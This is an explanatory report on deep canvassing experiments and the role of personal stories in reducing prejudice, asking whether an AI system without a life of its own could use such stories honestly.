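# Personal stories in deep canvassing, and whether an AI with no life of its own can use them honestly

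## What is deep canvassing, and where do the stories come in?

Deep canvassing is a way of changing minds on contested political issues through one conversation of about ten minutes, usually on the voter's doorstep. The canvasser asks what the voter thinks, listens without judging, tells a personal story and asks for one back. Campaigners have used it mostly to change attitudes toward an outgroup (the group the attitude is about), such as transgender people or unauthorized immigrants. According to Scientific American's *How to Shift Anti-Transgender Attitudes*, an ordinary canvasser asks a few short questions to find out whom or what the voter supports, then moves on. A deep canvasser mostly lets the voter talk.

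The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who have run the best-known trials of deep canvassing, call the story-trading part the "non-judgmental exchange of narratives", or narrative exchange for short. They define it in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) as trying to persuade someone by "providing to or eliciting from them narratives about relevant personal experiences" while listening to their views without judgment. This definition includes canvassers who only ask for stories and those who only tell them.

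An AI system cannot simply copy narrative exchange. A language model can ask questions and respond to the answers without criticism, but it has no childhood, family or neighbours, so any story it told about its own would be invented. How much this limits it depends on what the stories do in the conversation.

### From Proposition 8 to a retracted paper

Deep canvassing grew out of the losing campaign against Proposition 8, the ballot initiative that California voters passed in November 2008 to make same-sex marriage illegal in the state. The Los Angeles LGBT Center, then the L.A. Gay and Lesbian Center, sent staff and volunteers into precincts where most people had voted for the measure. One of the Center's staff, writing in The Advocate (2010), counted more than 7,500 face-to-face conversations with voters since January 2009. Dave Fleischer, who wrote a study of why the campaign lost, took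 charge of the Center's canvassing programme, the Leadership LAB, in 2010, according to College Commons' *David Fleischer*.

The LAB trains its canvassers to tell stories about people they love. In answers published by LGBT News Now, Eden Mayle, a field manager there, said these stories are meant to give voters room to reflect on their own experiences and values, and that voters then change their own minds. If she is right, the canvasser's story serves mainly to draw out the voter's. But this is a practitioner's explanation, and for years nobody had tested the method in a sound experiment.

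In December 2014, Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia, published a paper in *Science* on conversations about same-sex marriage. They reported that talking with a gay canvasser for about 20 minutes made people much warmer toward gay people for over a year, while the changes produced by straight canvassers faded within weeks. On this evidence, the canvasser's identity mattered a great deal.

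Broockman and Kalla, then graduate students at Berkeley, admired the study and wanted to extend it. Their pilot, in May 2015, had a much lower response rate than LaCour and Green had reported. They called the survey firm they believed had done the earlier work, but it had never heard of the project. Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015), in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, then showed that the voters' starting scores on a 101-point "feeling thermometer" (a survey question on how warmly people feel toward a group) were statistically indistinguishable from those in a 2012 national survey, although the voters supposedly all lived in Los Angeles County. The later scores looked like the starting scores with bell-shaped random noise added.

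Green asked for a retraction, and McNutt, the editor of *Science*, granted it on 28 May in *Editorial retraction* (2015). Her two established reasons were that LaCour had misdescribed the payments to respondents and had made a false statement about his funding. She added that he had not produced the original survey data. LaCour did not agree to the retraction. The retraction removed the evidence for deep canvassing without showing that deep canvassing fails, so whether it works was about as uncertain as it had been in 2008.

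### The 2016 trial in South Florida

Broockman and Kalla went ahead with their own study, on a different issue. In December 2014 Miami-Dade County had passed an ordinance protecting transgender people from discrimination in housing, employment and public accommodations. The Leadership LAB and SAVE, a South Florida LGBT organization, feared a backlash and sent out canvassers. To measure the canvassers' effect, Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, first mailed 68,378 registered voters an invitation to an online survey that did not mention canvassing. They randomly assigned the 1,825 people who responded, by household, to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. Fifty-six canvassers, 15 of them transgender, then knocked on the doors.

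In the conversations about transgender people, the canvassers told voters that they might have to vote on the law, asked for their views and showed a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked each voter to talk about a time when others had judged them negatively for being different, and encouraged the voter to use that memory to understand some of what transgender people go through. Psychologists use the term "analogic perspective-taking" for recalling an experience of one's own that resembles an outgroup member's.

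The 501 voters who came to the door include both groups, so hundreds of them heard only about recycling, though the figure is often cited as the number who had the persuasive conversation. In every follow-up survey, from three days to three months later, the voters whom canvassers had approached about transgender people were more accepting of them than the recycling group. The conversations raised ratings of transgender people on the feeling thermometer by about 10 points, a little more than the 8.5 points by which Americans warmed toward gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. Transgender and other canvassers were both effective, which is hard to reconcile with what LaCour and Green had claimed.

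Kalla and Broockman later put this trial's effect at d = 0.16 among everyone who came to the door and 0.22 among those who took part. A small invented example can explain the three statistical ideas behind those figures.

Suppose 200 voters open the door, 100 for each kind of conversation, and later rate transgender people from 0 to 100. The recycling group averages 50 and the other group 54. Whether four points is a large difference depends on how widely the ratings vary, which is measured by the standard deviation. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 25 points, d is 4/25, or 0.16. If ratings also follow a bell curve, the average person in the persuaded group gives a higher rating than about 56% of the recycling group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

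That 0.16 is an intent-to-treat effect, so it averages over all 100 people the canvassers reached, including those who said they were busy and shut the door. If 27 people did this and the visit had no effect on them, the other 73 account for the whole 400-point difference, about 5.5 points each, which makes d = 0.22. Kalla and Broockman made the same kind of correction. They counted voters as taking part once the voters had told the canvasser how they felt about the policy, and they had to assume that conversations that ended before that point had no effect.

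The talk about recycling is a placebo conversation. People who open the door to a stranger probably differ from people who don't, so comparing the voters canvassers reached with the voters they didn't would be misleading. With a placebo, canvassers knock on all the doors in the same way, and the researchers compare only the people who answered.

The ten points on the thermometer and the d of 0.16 come from the same trial. The ten points are based on a single survey question, while the 0.16 is an average over an index of questions and all the surveys, and it includes the people who broke off.

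The evidence on the law itself is weaker. Support for it did not differ between the groups in the first two surveys. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many voters did not know the word "transgender", so they recorded this suspicion before the third survey and added a definition to the question. The persuaded group then scored 0.36 points higher on a scale from −3 to +3. The gap remained after the researchers showed everyone an attack ad, and it was 0.30 points after three months, but these last two results are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than the usual one. Broockman and Kalla also filed their first analysis plan after collecting the data, although before comparing the two groups.

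One trial with 501 voters would be a narrow base, but Kalla told Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025) that he and Broockman had since run "at least nine or 10 replications" on various issues. These are the two researchers' own studies, but they have posted their data openly, and open data exposed LaCour.

### One script, step by step

It is easier to see where the stories come in by looking at an actual script. In the months before the 2018 midterm elections, the Tennessee Immigrant and Refugee Rights Coalition and two Californian groups canvassed voters about unauthorized immigrants. Kalla and Broockman tested these conversations and published the scripts in the appendix to their 2020 paper. The Tennessee conversation goes as follows.

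1. The canvasser asks the voter to rate a policy on immigrants from 0 to 10 and to name the considerations on each side. This takes no experience of any kind on the canvasser's part.
2. The canvasser asks about the voter's own experience with immigrants. Here the voter needs a past, and the canvasser needs only to listen.
3. The canvasser tells a story about an immigrant whom he or she knows. Canvassers who are immigrants may tell their own. For the first time, the speaker must have lived something, or at least have known someone who did.
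4. Both tell of a time when someone showed them compassion when they really needed it. Canvassers learned in training to concentrate on this step. It requires a canvasser who has been in need.
5. The canvasser takes up the voter's concerns and corrects common misconceptions. Facts are enough for this.
6. The canvasser makes the case, explaining why he or she supports more inclusive policies. That calls for a position and reasons, though not for any particular event.
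7. The canvasser asks for a second rating, and asks whether and why the conversation changed the voter's view.

Canvassers draw on their own past only in the immigration story and the compassion story, but those two stories are a large part of the conversation. Across the three sites, voters who came to the door in this version talked for 11 minutes on average, and 77% of them shared a personal story.

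The compassion question came from a lot of trial and error. Immigration Strategic Messaging Project's *Deep Canvass, Deep Change* (2019), the partner organizations' own account, lists the prompts that worked less well: whether voters had ever felt like an outsider, when they had felt afraid, whether they had given someone a second chance, and whether they had made a hard sacrifice for their family. The teams went through 25 versions of the script. They also tried asking about a time the voter had shown compassion to someone else, but canvassers felt this led to less understanding of what unauthorized immigrants go through.

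That makes sense if analogic perspective-taking is at work. Remembering a time they needed help briefly brings voters closer to the immigrant's position, while remembering a time they helped someone puts them in the position of the citizen deciding whether to be generous. But the teams chose the question based on their impressions at the door and did not run a randomized comparison of prompts.

Other versions of the method put the stories elsewhere. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Deep Canvassing Handout* (2024) has the canvasser first ask how strongly the voter feels, on a scale from 1 to 10, and then tell a story about "someone affected by the issue", who need not be the canvasser or anyone the canvasser has met. The canvasser's own story comes late and briefly describes how he or she reached a position. The canvasser's life therefore has a smaller part in this conversation than it had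 in Tennessee.

### Why a story may meet less resistance than an argument

Kalla and Broockman argue that people resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image. Changing their minds means admitting an error, and it may mean giving up an attitude that supports their self-esteem, such as loyalty to a party. It can also make them feel manipulated, which threatens their sense of autonomy. Condemning a voter's opinion makes all of this worse, so a campaign that calls its opponents' supporters deplorable may harden the views of people it needs to win over.

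An argument does some of the same damage, though more politely. The listener recognizes it as an attempt to persuade, and it makes an explicit claim that the listener can dispute. A voter who hears that immigrants are only a small share of the population can reply that they will still compete for jobs. It is harder to rebut a story about what happened to somebody's neighbour. Psychologists have found that listeners often become absorbed in a story and think about it less critically than they would about an argument. Listeners also tend to see stories as entertainment, and so as less manipulative.

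A canvasser's story is an attempt to persuade, and part of its advantage is that the listener is less likely to treat it as one. This may not be much of a worry when the story is true and the canvasser has said openly which side they are on, but it is a bigger worry when the story is false.

Listening plays a separate role. A canvasser who asks for a voter's opinion without judging it gives the voter a little affirmation, which lets the voter acknowledge another view without losing face. Canvassers also ask questions that lead voters to draw their own conclusions from the stories, ideally aloud. Kalla and Broockman call this self-persuasion, reasoning that people find an opinion least threatening when they have just voiced it themselves. Canvassers told them afterwards that it seemed to happen often. This part of the explanation doesn't require the canvasser to have a story.

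Most of the support for these ideas comes from laboratory and survey experiments, and Kalla and Broockman concede that their field trials cannot isolate a mechanism. The Florida trial is especially hard to interpret because the canvassers explained what "transgender" means, showed a video, listened, and drew out the voter's memories, and any of these could have produced the effect. Measuring what the stories contribute requires comparing the full conversation with one that leaves them out but is otherwise the same. In 2018 the researchers assigned a third of their voters to a conversation without the stories.

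## How much of the effect comes from the stories?

The most direct evidence on what the stories add comes from the 2018 trial on unauthorized immigrants, which Kalla and Broockman call Experiment 1. The three partner organizations canvassed in central Tennessee, Fresno and Orange County, in areas where they expected many voters to be hostile to unauthorized immigrants. None had tried to reduce prejudice through conversation before. The canvassers' average age was 25.

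The researchers invited 217,600 registered voters by mail to an online survey, which they presented as the start of a series with no particular link to immigration. They then randomly divided the 7,870 people who responded, household by household, into three groups of almost equal size:

- The full conversation had both exchanges of stories, one about immigrants and one about receiving compassion, as well as the facts and arguments.
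- The short conversation left out the stories and kept the rest. The canvasser still asked for the voter's view, corrected misconceptions and made the case for inclusive policies, much as in a traditional political canvass.
- The placebo conversation took about a minute and dealt with news habits, gun violence or housing, depending on the site.

Canvassers reached 2,374 of these voters at their doors. Of those, 1,578 answered a survey that began four days later, and 1,384 answered the last survey, on average four and a half months after the visit. The surveys had six questions on policy and seven on prejudice, such as whether respondents would mind living in an area with undocumented immigrants.

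Across all the surveys, the full conversation made voters more favourable to immigrants than the placebo did, by d = 0.08. The short conversation produced d = 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference of 0.06 is the best estimate of what the stories contributed. If the stories made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred trials. Among voters who took part, the effects were 0.12 for the full conversation and 0.03 for the short one.

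The table gives these differences for each survey, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more support for inclusive policies or less prejudice, and an asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison | 1 week | 1 month | 3–6 months | All surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation against placebo, policy | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
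| Full conversation against placebo, prejudice | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05* | 0.07 |
| Full against short conversation, policy | 0.08 | 0.04* | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Full against short conversation, prejudice | 0.06 | 0.03* | 0.03* | 0.05 |

The evidence that stories have a lasting effect is stronger for policy support than for prejudice. After three to six months, voters in the full-conversation group were still 0.07 more supportive of inclusive policies than voters in the short-conversation group. By then the two groups differed by only 0.03 on prejudice, which could easily be due to chance.

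The stories may account for nearly all of the effect or for a fairly small part of it. The estimated policy difference of 0.06 is three quarters of the 0.08 effect, but its t-statistic is 2.57, which implies a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from about 0.01 to 0.11.

The short conversation also helps with the worry that people tell a survey what they think the researchers want to hear. Voters who only heard a canvasser argue for immigrants' rights had the same reason to please as voters who also traded stories with the canvasser. If politeness explained the results, the short conversation should have produced an effect too.

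The average voter strongly supported 29% of the survey's inclusive policies in the placebo group and 33% in the full-conversation group. On one policy, legal status for people who came to the country illegally as children and finished high school there, the full conversation raised strong support by 4.7 percentage points, or about one more strong supporter for every 21 voters who came to the door. The short conversation did not raise strong support for this policy.

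Much of the change was in the intensity of people's views. The share of policies they supported at all rose by only 2.2 points, just short of statistical significance. The researchers had not pre-registered these breakdowns (committed to them publicly in advance) and offer them as illustrations. They also warn that a campaign would need a very large number of such conversations to detectably change public opinion or an election result.

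### Eleven minutes against five

The full conversation lasted 11 minutes on average and the short one lasted 5. Voters may have softened their views because a friendly stranger spent about twice as long with them, whatever they talked about.

Kalla and Broockman reply that in Experiment 2, on attitudes toward transgender people, conversations averaging 10.5 minutes did no better than conversations averaging 7.7 minutes. In the shorter ones, canvassers relied on a video story instead of trading stories with the voter. The researchers also argue that if canvassers had filled the missing six minutes with more arguments, nobody could have told whether the stories were strong or the added arguments were weak. So they removed a component without replacing it, as earlier experimenters on voter turnout had done.

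Six minutes of friendly talk about the neighbourhood would have tested the more natural suspicion, that time and attention matter, although any filler brings its own content. The comparison from Experiment 2 doesn't settle this either, because both versions lasted longer than five minutes and included a story, and the researchers concede that they measured the difference between the two imprecisely.

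Experiment 3 is more helpful. Canvassers telephoned voters about transgender people, told their own stories and asked voters for theirs. These calls averaged 6.6 minutes, and they shifted attitudes by d = 0.04, or 0.08 among those who took part. The short conversation on immigration, which was only slightly briefer but left out the stories, had no detectable effect. The comparison is loose, since the issue and the medium also differed.

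Experiment 1 also doesn't separate the effects of the different stories. The short conversation left out all of them: the canvasser's story about an immigrant, the voter's experiences with immigrants, and both people's memories of receiving compassion. Any of these might have produced the effect.

### Which stories do the work?

Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, took the bundle apart. They distinguish three strategies, and the Tennessee script had a place for each:

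- In analogic perspective-taking, the aim of the compassion question, the voter recalls a parallel experience.
- In vicarious perspective-giving, the voter tells the story of an outgroup member whom he or she knows. The question about the voter's experience with immigrants invites such a story.
- In perspective-getting, the voter hears about the experience of an outgroup member. The canvasser's story about an immigrant provides this.

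Analogic perspective-taking and vicarious perspective-giving both require voters to draw on their past, while perspective-getting only requires them to listen. It also doesn't specify who tells the story. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a paper on using chatbots to talk with people who post toxic comments, describes perspective-getting as hearing a narrative based on an outgroup member's experience.

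Earlier trials had used these strategies together. In three field studies and a survey experiment, researchers varied them one at a time. In the field studies, the effect did not shrink when canvassers dropped the prompts for analogic perspective-taking and vicarious perspective-giving. Conversations that used only perspective-getting produced a lasting reduction in exclusionary attitudes. The survey experiment gave a similar result, as did analyses that compared people with themselves instead of with a control group.

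Perspective-getting stood out partly because the other techniques proved unnecessary. Hearing about an outgroup member was enough on its own, and conversations still worked when the voter recalled no parallel experience and told no story about an acquaintance.

Kalla and Broockman also found that perspective-getting activates several psychological mechanisms. That could make it more dependable than a strategy that relies on one, because a story that doesn't make a listener sympathetic may still change what they think immigrants are like.

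There may also be a practical reason, which is that a campaign can choose and rehearse the story its canvassers tell but can't control what a voter remembers. Some voters know no immigrants, and others know one they dislike. A voter may recall a moment of kindness but see no connection with immigration. Some voters don't tell a story when asked. In the version of Experiment 2 that called for stories from both canvassers and voters, canvassers told theirs in 85% of the conversations that began, and voters told theirs in 69%.

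If the 2023 findings also hold for the Tennessee conversation, most of the persuasion came from the story about an immigrant, even though the people who designed the scripts had canvassers concentrate on the compassion exchange and gave the story less of the training.

Finding no loss is weaker evidence than finding an effect, because differences between two working versions are small. An experiment needs four times the sample to detect a difference half as large. To detect a drop from 0.08 to 0.06 when a prompt is left out, researchers would need about sixteen times as many voters as they need to tell 0.08 from zero. The voter's own story may therefore still add a little, especially for some voters.

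The finding removes part of the difficulty for an AI system, because the conversation seems to work without the compassion exchange, in which an AI can't honestly take a turn. The conversation still seems to need a story about someone in the outgroup.

### Does good listening make the story more persuasive?

Kalla and Broockman had expected listening without judgment to make the story more effective. Experiment 1 did not test this, because canvassers asked for the voter's opinion in both versions.

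Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Listen for a change?*. They had 1,485 people in the United States talk by video for about ten minutes with professional canvassers working under the researchers' instructions. According to Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (2025), the conversations were about whether unauthorized immigrants should have access to in-state tuition, the lower fees that public universities charge residents of their state.

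The researchers separately randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened to the participant's opinions attentively and without judgment. A conversation could therefore include both, only one, or neither. If being listened to makes people more receptive, the story should have a larger effect on participants whom the canvasser listened to in this way.

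The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions on policy, both immediately and five weeks later, and adding good listening did not make it more persuasive. Participants thought better of the canvassers who listened well, were less defensive with them and gave the subject more thought, so bad listening by the canvassers does not explain the result.

This trial also better answers the objection about length. The conversations lasted about ten minutes, so the story's advantage is hard to attribute to extra time unless the conversations without a story were much shorter.

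Other research on listening fits this result fairly well. *Harmony in political discourse* (2025) reports several studies in which good listening made speakers more open to their political opponents but did not change their political attitudes. One of these studies is a weaker test than a live exchange because its 741 participants only watched a video of a listener and imagined being in the conversation.

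DeMarree (2023) reviewed research on listening and attitudes and concluded that people who feel listened to come to hold clearer, more nuanced and less extreme views. This finding and the previous one can both be true. If strong opponents and supporters of immigration both move a little toward the middle, the average hardly changes, and an experiment that compares averages will find no persuasion.

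Listening may still matter in ways the video experiment could not detect. Its participants had agreed to a conversation, whereas a voter at the door can end one at any moment. In Experiment 1, about 70% of the voters whom canvassers reached for the full conversation stayed to the end, and fewer would plausibly have stayed with a canvasser who seemed uninterested. Nobody has measured how much of deep canvassing's effect depends on keeping voters at the door this way.

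An AI system can easily do the listening part of deep canvassing, but evidence from Santoro and colleagues suggests that listening makes the conversation more pleasant and does not replace the personal story.

### Weaker and mixed results on other issues

Effects have been smaller since the Florida trial's d = 0.16, at 0.08 in both Experiments 1 and 2 and 0.04 in the telephone version. In their pre-registration, Kalla and Broockman predicted a drop in the two transgender trials because the new partner organizations had far less practice than the Florida canvassers. They suggest that the effect in Experiment 1 may also have been smaller because opinions on immigration are more settled than opinions on transgender people.

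The method has also had mixed results when researchers applied it to groups other than immigrants and transgender people. Hertel-Fernandez and Porter (2021), in *Analogic Perspective-Taking and Attitudes Toward Political Organizations*, worked with the Iowa State Education Association, a teachers' union that wanted to improve its public image. The union paid for the experiment but had no control over its design or analysis.

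In late 2019 they recruited 3,300 people online to match the national population, and another 700 from Iowa and five nearby states. Four groups watched a video in which a union member told a story from her own experience. Two groups heard about winning fairer contracts, and the other two about a food pantry that her local branch ran. One group for each story then did a written exercise. After the contract story, for example, they described a time when a supervisor had treated them unfairly, and compared it with the experience of the union member, a teacher. A fifth group watched a video of the television painter Bob Ross.

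All four versions improved opinions of teachers' unions and raised support for collective bargaining. Across all outcomes, the story alone had an effect of about 0.20 standard deviations, compared with about 0.12 for the story followed by the exercise. Hertel-Fernandez and Porter call this gap suggestive, since it stops being significant once they adjust for the participants' characteristics. People who did the exercise spent nearly two and a half minutes longer on the survey, with no visible benefit.

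This agrees with the finding that hearing a story is enough, though in a different setting, where participants typed their memories into a text box and nobody responded. Active recall might make an attitude last longer, but the researchers surveyed participants only once, right after the video, so they would have missed this.

The same videos also raised support for some measures that unions fight, such as a rule that they must hold regular elections to keep their right to bargain, and another that they must get members' permission before spending money on elections. To find out why, the researchers asked 1,713 other people in 2020 how helpful such policies would be to teachers' unions, on a scale from 1 to 7. Respondents gave the permission rule 4.9 and the regular elections 4.8, not far below the 5.2 for collective bargaining. Republicans rated the permission rule as more helpful than bargaining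 rights. Many people who had just warmed to unions may have backed these measures because they thought the measures would help unions.

As with the Florida ordinance, a story can make people like a group more, but that feeling affects their opinion of a law only once they understand the law. Experiment 1 gives no reason to think that facts alone would persuade people. Facts may be more useful alongside a story. *When hearts meet minds*, by Adida, Lo and colleagues, reports that perspective-getting and information have complementary effects on attitudes to including refugees.

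Durability is a problem in at least one other trial. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (Brock-Petroshius and Gilens, 2025) reports a pre-registered, placebo-controlled experiment on support for reducing the number of people in jail. Canvassers talked explicitly about anti-Black racism in the criminal legal system in half of the deep canvassing conversations and did not mention race in the other half. Both versions raised support for reducing jail populations and for related policies one week later, but the gains held up poorly after participants saw an opposing message, and again at six months.

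That contrasts with the trials on transgender people, where an opposing advertisement made almost no difference. The difference may come from the issue, since a voter can picture one immigrant's life more easily than the effects of a jail policy. But the trials also differ in their canvassers, scripts and opposing messages, so this is a guess. The result does show that durable effects on immigration do not guarantee durable effects on other issues.

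Neighbours can also change what a conversation achieves. In a field experiment on attitudes to refugees in northwestern Uganda, Larson and Lewis (2024) found that perspective-taking warmed people's views in the short term. Informal talk afterwards spread the effect through social ties to households that had not taken part. Households became warmer or cooler toward refugees depending on whom they heard from. Surveys of only the people who had the conversation miss these effects on other households.

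Kalla and Broockman cite an earlier experiment of their own in which stories did not persuade people during door-to-door canvassing about abortion. They leave open whether the method could work on a subject such as climate change, where canvassers and voters may find it harder to come up with a personal story.

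## Must the story be the canvasser's own?

Canvassers who have no personal story that fits the issue might use someone else's. Kalla and Broockman tried this in Experiment 2, which they ran in 2016 with four organizations in Atlanta, Cleveland, Jacksonville and Scottsdale, Arizona. The canvassers talked with voters about transgender people and carried a video on their smartphones. In it, a transgender woman whom neither the canvassers nor the voters knew describes how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's restroom, until other customers stepped in and she could use the one she had chosen.

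The researchers mailed survey invitations to 324,620 registered voters and randomly divided the 8,456 who responded, household by household, into three groups of about 2,800:

- In the version with personal stories, canvassers showed the video, told stories of their own and asked voters for theirs. The stories were about experiences with transgender people and about being treated differently.
- In the video-only version, canvassers showed the video and discussed it without judging the voter's views. They were not supposed to tell a story or ask for one.
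- The placebo was a brief conversation about banning plastic bags.

In both persuasive versions, canvassers also answered voters' concerns and argued for inclusive policies. They reached 1,858 people at their doors; 1,044 of them answered a survey a week later, and 989 answered another after a month. The surveys had nine questions on policy, such as whether the state should protect gay and transgender people from discrimination, and six on prejudice. Dozens of unrelated questions hid the surveys' connection with the visit.

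### The same effect without the personal stories

The two versions had the same overall effect, d = 0.08 among everyone who came to the door and 0.10 among those who took part. The table breaks this down, using the same units and asterisks as the earlier table on immigration, and adds the telephone trial (Experiment 3). For the last column, the researchers averaged each person's answers before comparing the groups, so its figures need not fall midway between those in the other two.

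| Conversation | Outcome | 1 week | 1 month | Both surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal stories and video | Policy | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Personal stories and video | Prejudice | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Video only | Policy | 0.07 | 0.05* | 0.07 |
| Video only | Prejudice | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Telephone, personal stories only | Policy | 0.03* | 0.03* | 0.03 |
| Telephone, personal stories only | Prejudice | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

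The video-only version worked even though canvassers neither told their own stories nor asked voters for theirs. This fits Kalla and Broockman's later finding that perspective-getting is enough. It also suggests that voters need not hear a story from someone who lived through it or knows the person who did.

According to the canvassers' own records, voters still told a personal story in 12% of the video-only conversations that got going, and canvassers told one in 19%. These lapses are too few to explain the result. Canvassers told their own stories in 85% of the conversations that called for them. If the video did nothing and only those stories persuaded anyone, the video-only version should have had about 19/85 of the full effect, or d = 0.02, but its effect was 0.08.

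The effect also persisted after people saw an opposing argument. Midway through each follow-up survey, the researchers showed everyone, including the placebo group, an advertisement from the other side. They analysed the questions before and after it separately, as they had committed to do in advance, and the effects were essentially identical. One advertisement in a survey is a much milder test than a hostile campaign, but the new attitudes did not collapse as soon as someone argued against them.

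It is less clear how long the effect of a stranger's story lasts. This trial's surveys ended after a month, while those on immigration ran for four and a half months. The video-only estimates are a little lower in the second survey than in the first, though a drop that small could easily be chance.

### What the tie leaves open

Both versions in this trial included the video, so the researchers compared the video alone with the video plus personal stories. The equal effects therefore do not show that a stranger's story works as well as the canvasser's own. Perhaps one vivid story is all a voter needs, and a second adds little whoever tells it. To compare the two kinds of story, the trial would have needed another group of voters who heard personal stories at the door without seeing the video.

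The experiment also had no group that heard only the arguments. The short conversation in Experiment 1 had no detectable effect without stories, so the video probably caused most of the effect here. But that conversation was about immigrants, whom most voters have already heard a great deal about. A plain explanation of the word "transgender" might have had some effect by itself.

The comparison is also too imprecise for Kalla and Broockman to rule out a meaningful difference between the two versions. Judging by the statistics they report for each version against the placebo, the study could easily have missed a true gap of 0.04, which is half of the whole effect. The similar results are therefore good evidence that a stranger's story works, but weak evidence that it works equally well.

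In Experiment 2, a canvasser still came to the door, showed the video on a phone and talked about it, in conversations that averaged nearly eight minutes. A voter could ask what the canvasser thought of the manager's behaviour and hear a person's own view. The visit may also have made the story more credible, because people rarely spend an afternoon showing strangers a video they don't believe in. An AI system could show the same video and ask the same questions afterwards, but it couldn't offer that kind of assurance, and the experiment doesn't show how much the assurance matters.

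### Does it matter who the canvasser is?

The trials also let us compare canvassers who belong to the outgroup with those who don't. In Experiment 1, the full conversation had an effect of d = 0.12 with immigrant canvassers and 0.08 with non-immigrant canvassers. Immigrant canvassers could tell their own stories, so this difference might suggest that first-hand experience helps.

The estimates are too imprecise to show that immigrant canvassers had a larger effect than the others. The 95% confidence interval for immigrant canvassers runs from about 0.01 to 0.23, and the interval for the others, from about 0.03 to 0.13, lies entirely inside it. The conversation worked with both Latino and non-Latino canvassers. In Experiment 2, transgender canvassers held 37% of the conversations, and both they and the cisgender (non-transgender) canvassers changed voters' attitudes. None of the findings in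 the three experiments depended to a statistically significant degree on whether the canvasser belonged to the outgroup.

Meeting a friendly immigrant or transgender person doesn't seem enough to explain why voters changed their minds, though psychologists have long argued that contact between groups can reduce prejudice. Such contact can't have been necessary, since canvassers who didn't belong to the group in question also succeeded. It doesn't seem to have been sufficient either, since immigrants were among the canvassers who held the short conversation in Experiment 1, which had no detectable effect. Kalla and Broockman add that a few minutes on a doorstep meet hardly any of the conditions that the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954 for contact that reduces prejudice.

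The scripts still let non-immigrant canvassers tell the story of a friend or family member. This is a relayed account, meaning a real person's experience told by someone else who attributes it to that person. The teller has a connection with the person in the story. A canvasser who talks about a neighbour can say how they met, what the neighbour is like and how she is doing now, and can answer a voter's doubts from memory.

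An AI system has no neighbour to talk about. The video is closer to its situation, because the canvassers had no connection with the woman in it. But she tells the story herself, and voters can see and hear her. The canvasser doesn't have to vouch for her account or get its details right.

Neither experiment tested canvassers retelling a stranger's story in their own words, which is what a chatbot would do if it recounted a real immigrant's experience and said whose it was. The University of Wisconsin–Madison handout permits such stories, but it is a training aid and contains no measurements. The evidence supports a second-hand story from someone who knows the person and a first-hand story from a stranger on a screen. A second-hand story about a stranger lacks both the personal connection of the first and the first-hand telling of the second.

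### Stories over the telephone

Experiment 3 used telephone calls instead of face-to-face conversations. It took place in the same four areas as Experiment 2, among people who lived outside the canvassing area or whose households the canvassers had never reached. The researchers assigned 6,879 of them to a conversation about transgender people and 6,888 to a brief placebo call. Canvassers got through to 2,637 people. Of these, 1,943 answered the survey after a week and 1,897 after a month.

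The callers could not show a video over the phone, so they relied on personal stories, using the same prompts as the canvassers in the personal-story version of Experiment 2. The effect was d = 0.04, half that of the door-to-door conversations. It was clearer on prejudice than on policy, where neither survey alone showed a significant effect and the two combined were only just significant. An opposing advertisement made little difference, as it had at the door.

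Much of the shortfall seems to come from people who hung up early. The telephone effect was 0.08 among those who took part, twice the effect among everyone reached, which implies that only about half of those reached took part. In Experiment 2, the effect was 0.10 among those who took part and 0.08 among everyone reached, so about four in five took part. People who stayed on the line therefore changed nearly as much as those who talked on the doorstep, although the shares are approximate because of rounding and the effect estimates are noisy.

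This is partly good news for an AI system, because the people on the telephone saw no face and no smartphone, and a story from an unfamiliar voice still shifted their attitudes a little. But the callers told their own stories, so the trial gives no support for telling someone else's story over the telephone. It also shows how much can be lost when people can easily leave the conversation. Closing a chat window is at least as easy as hanging up, and it isn't rude to anybody.

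### Recorded and written stories without a canvasser

Other researchers have left out the canvasser and shown people a story during a survey. Moore-Berg, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives about Deported Migrants who Served in the U.S. Military Reduce Animosity*, first compared three media interventions in an experiment with 2,050 people. The most effective was a video about undocumented immigrants who had served in the American armed forces and whom the government later deported because of their legal status. It reduced hostility toward immigrants and support for anti-immigrant policies, especially among Republicans.

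The winner of a message tournament often looks better than it is, because luck can help a message win. Moore-Berg's team guarded against this with a second study of 3,000 partisan voters, nationally representative this time, and found the same pattern. The video's subject may explain part of its success. Many Republicans already admire military service, so the story gave them a reason to sympathize that came from their own values. A campaign that can choose among many people's stories is more likely to find one like this than a canvasser who must draw on their own life.

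Magni and Ponce de León (2023) embedded experiments in surveys of 2,100 people in the United States and 1,200 in Brazil. Respondents who encountered personal stories about immigrants' economic contributions, or about the violence immigrants might face if deported, were substantially less likely to support deporting undocumented immigrants. The results were very similar in both countries, although the countries differ in their share of immigrants and in their initial support for deportation.

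A chatbot usually communicates in text, and written stories may be less persuasive than filmed ones. Three survey experiments in Colombia, with 12,277 participants between 2021 and 2023, used stories about Venezuelan migrants that drew on real testimonies. A written story about medicine shortages in Venezuela hardly changed support for open immigration (0.02 standard deviations). In a later experiment, a video of the same story raised support by 0.15 standard deviations. These results come from separate experiments, but chance alone would not easily produce a gap this large. Film can add a face, a voice and music, which make it easier to feel something for the person.

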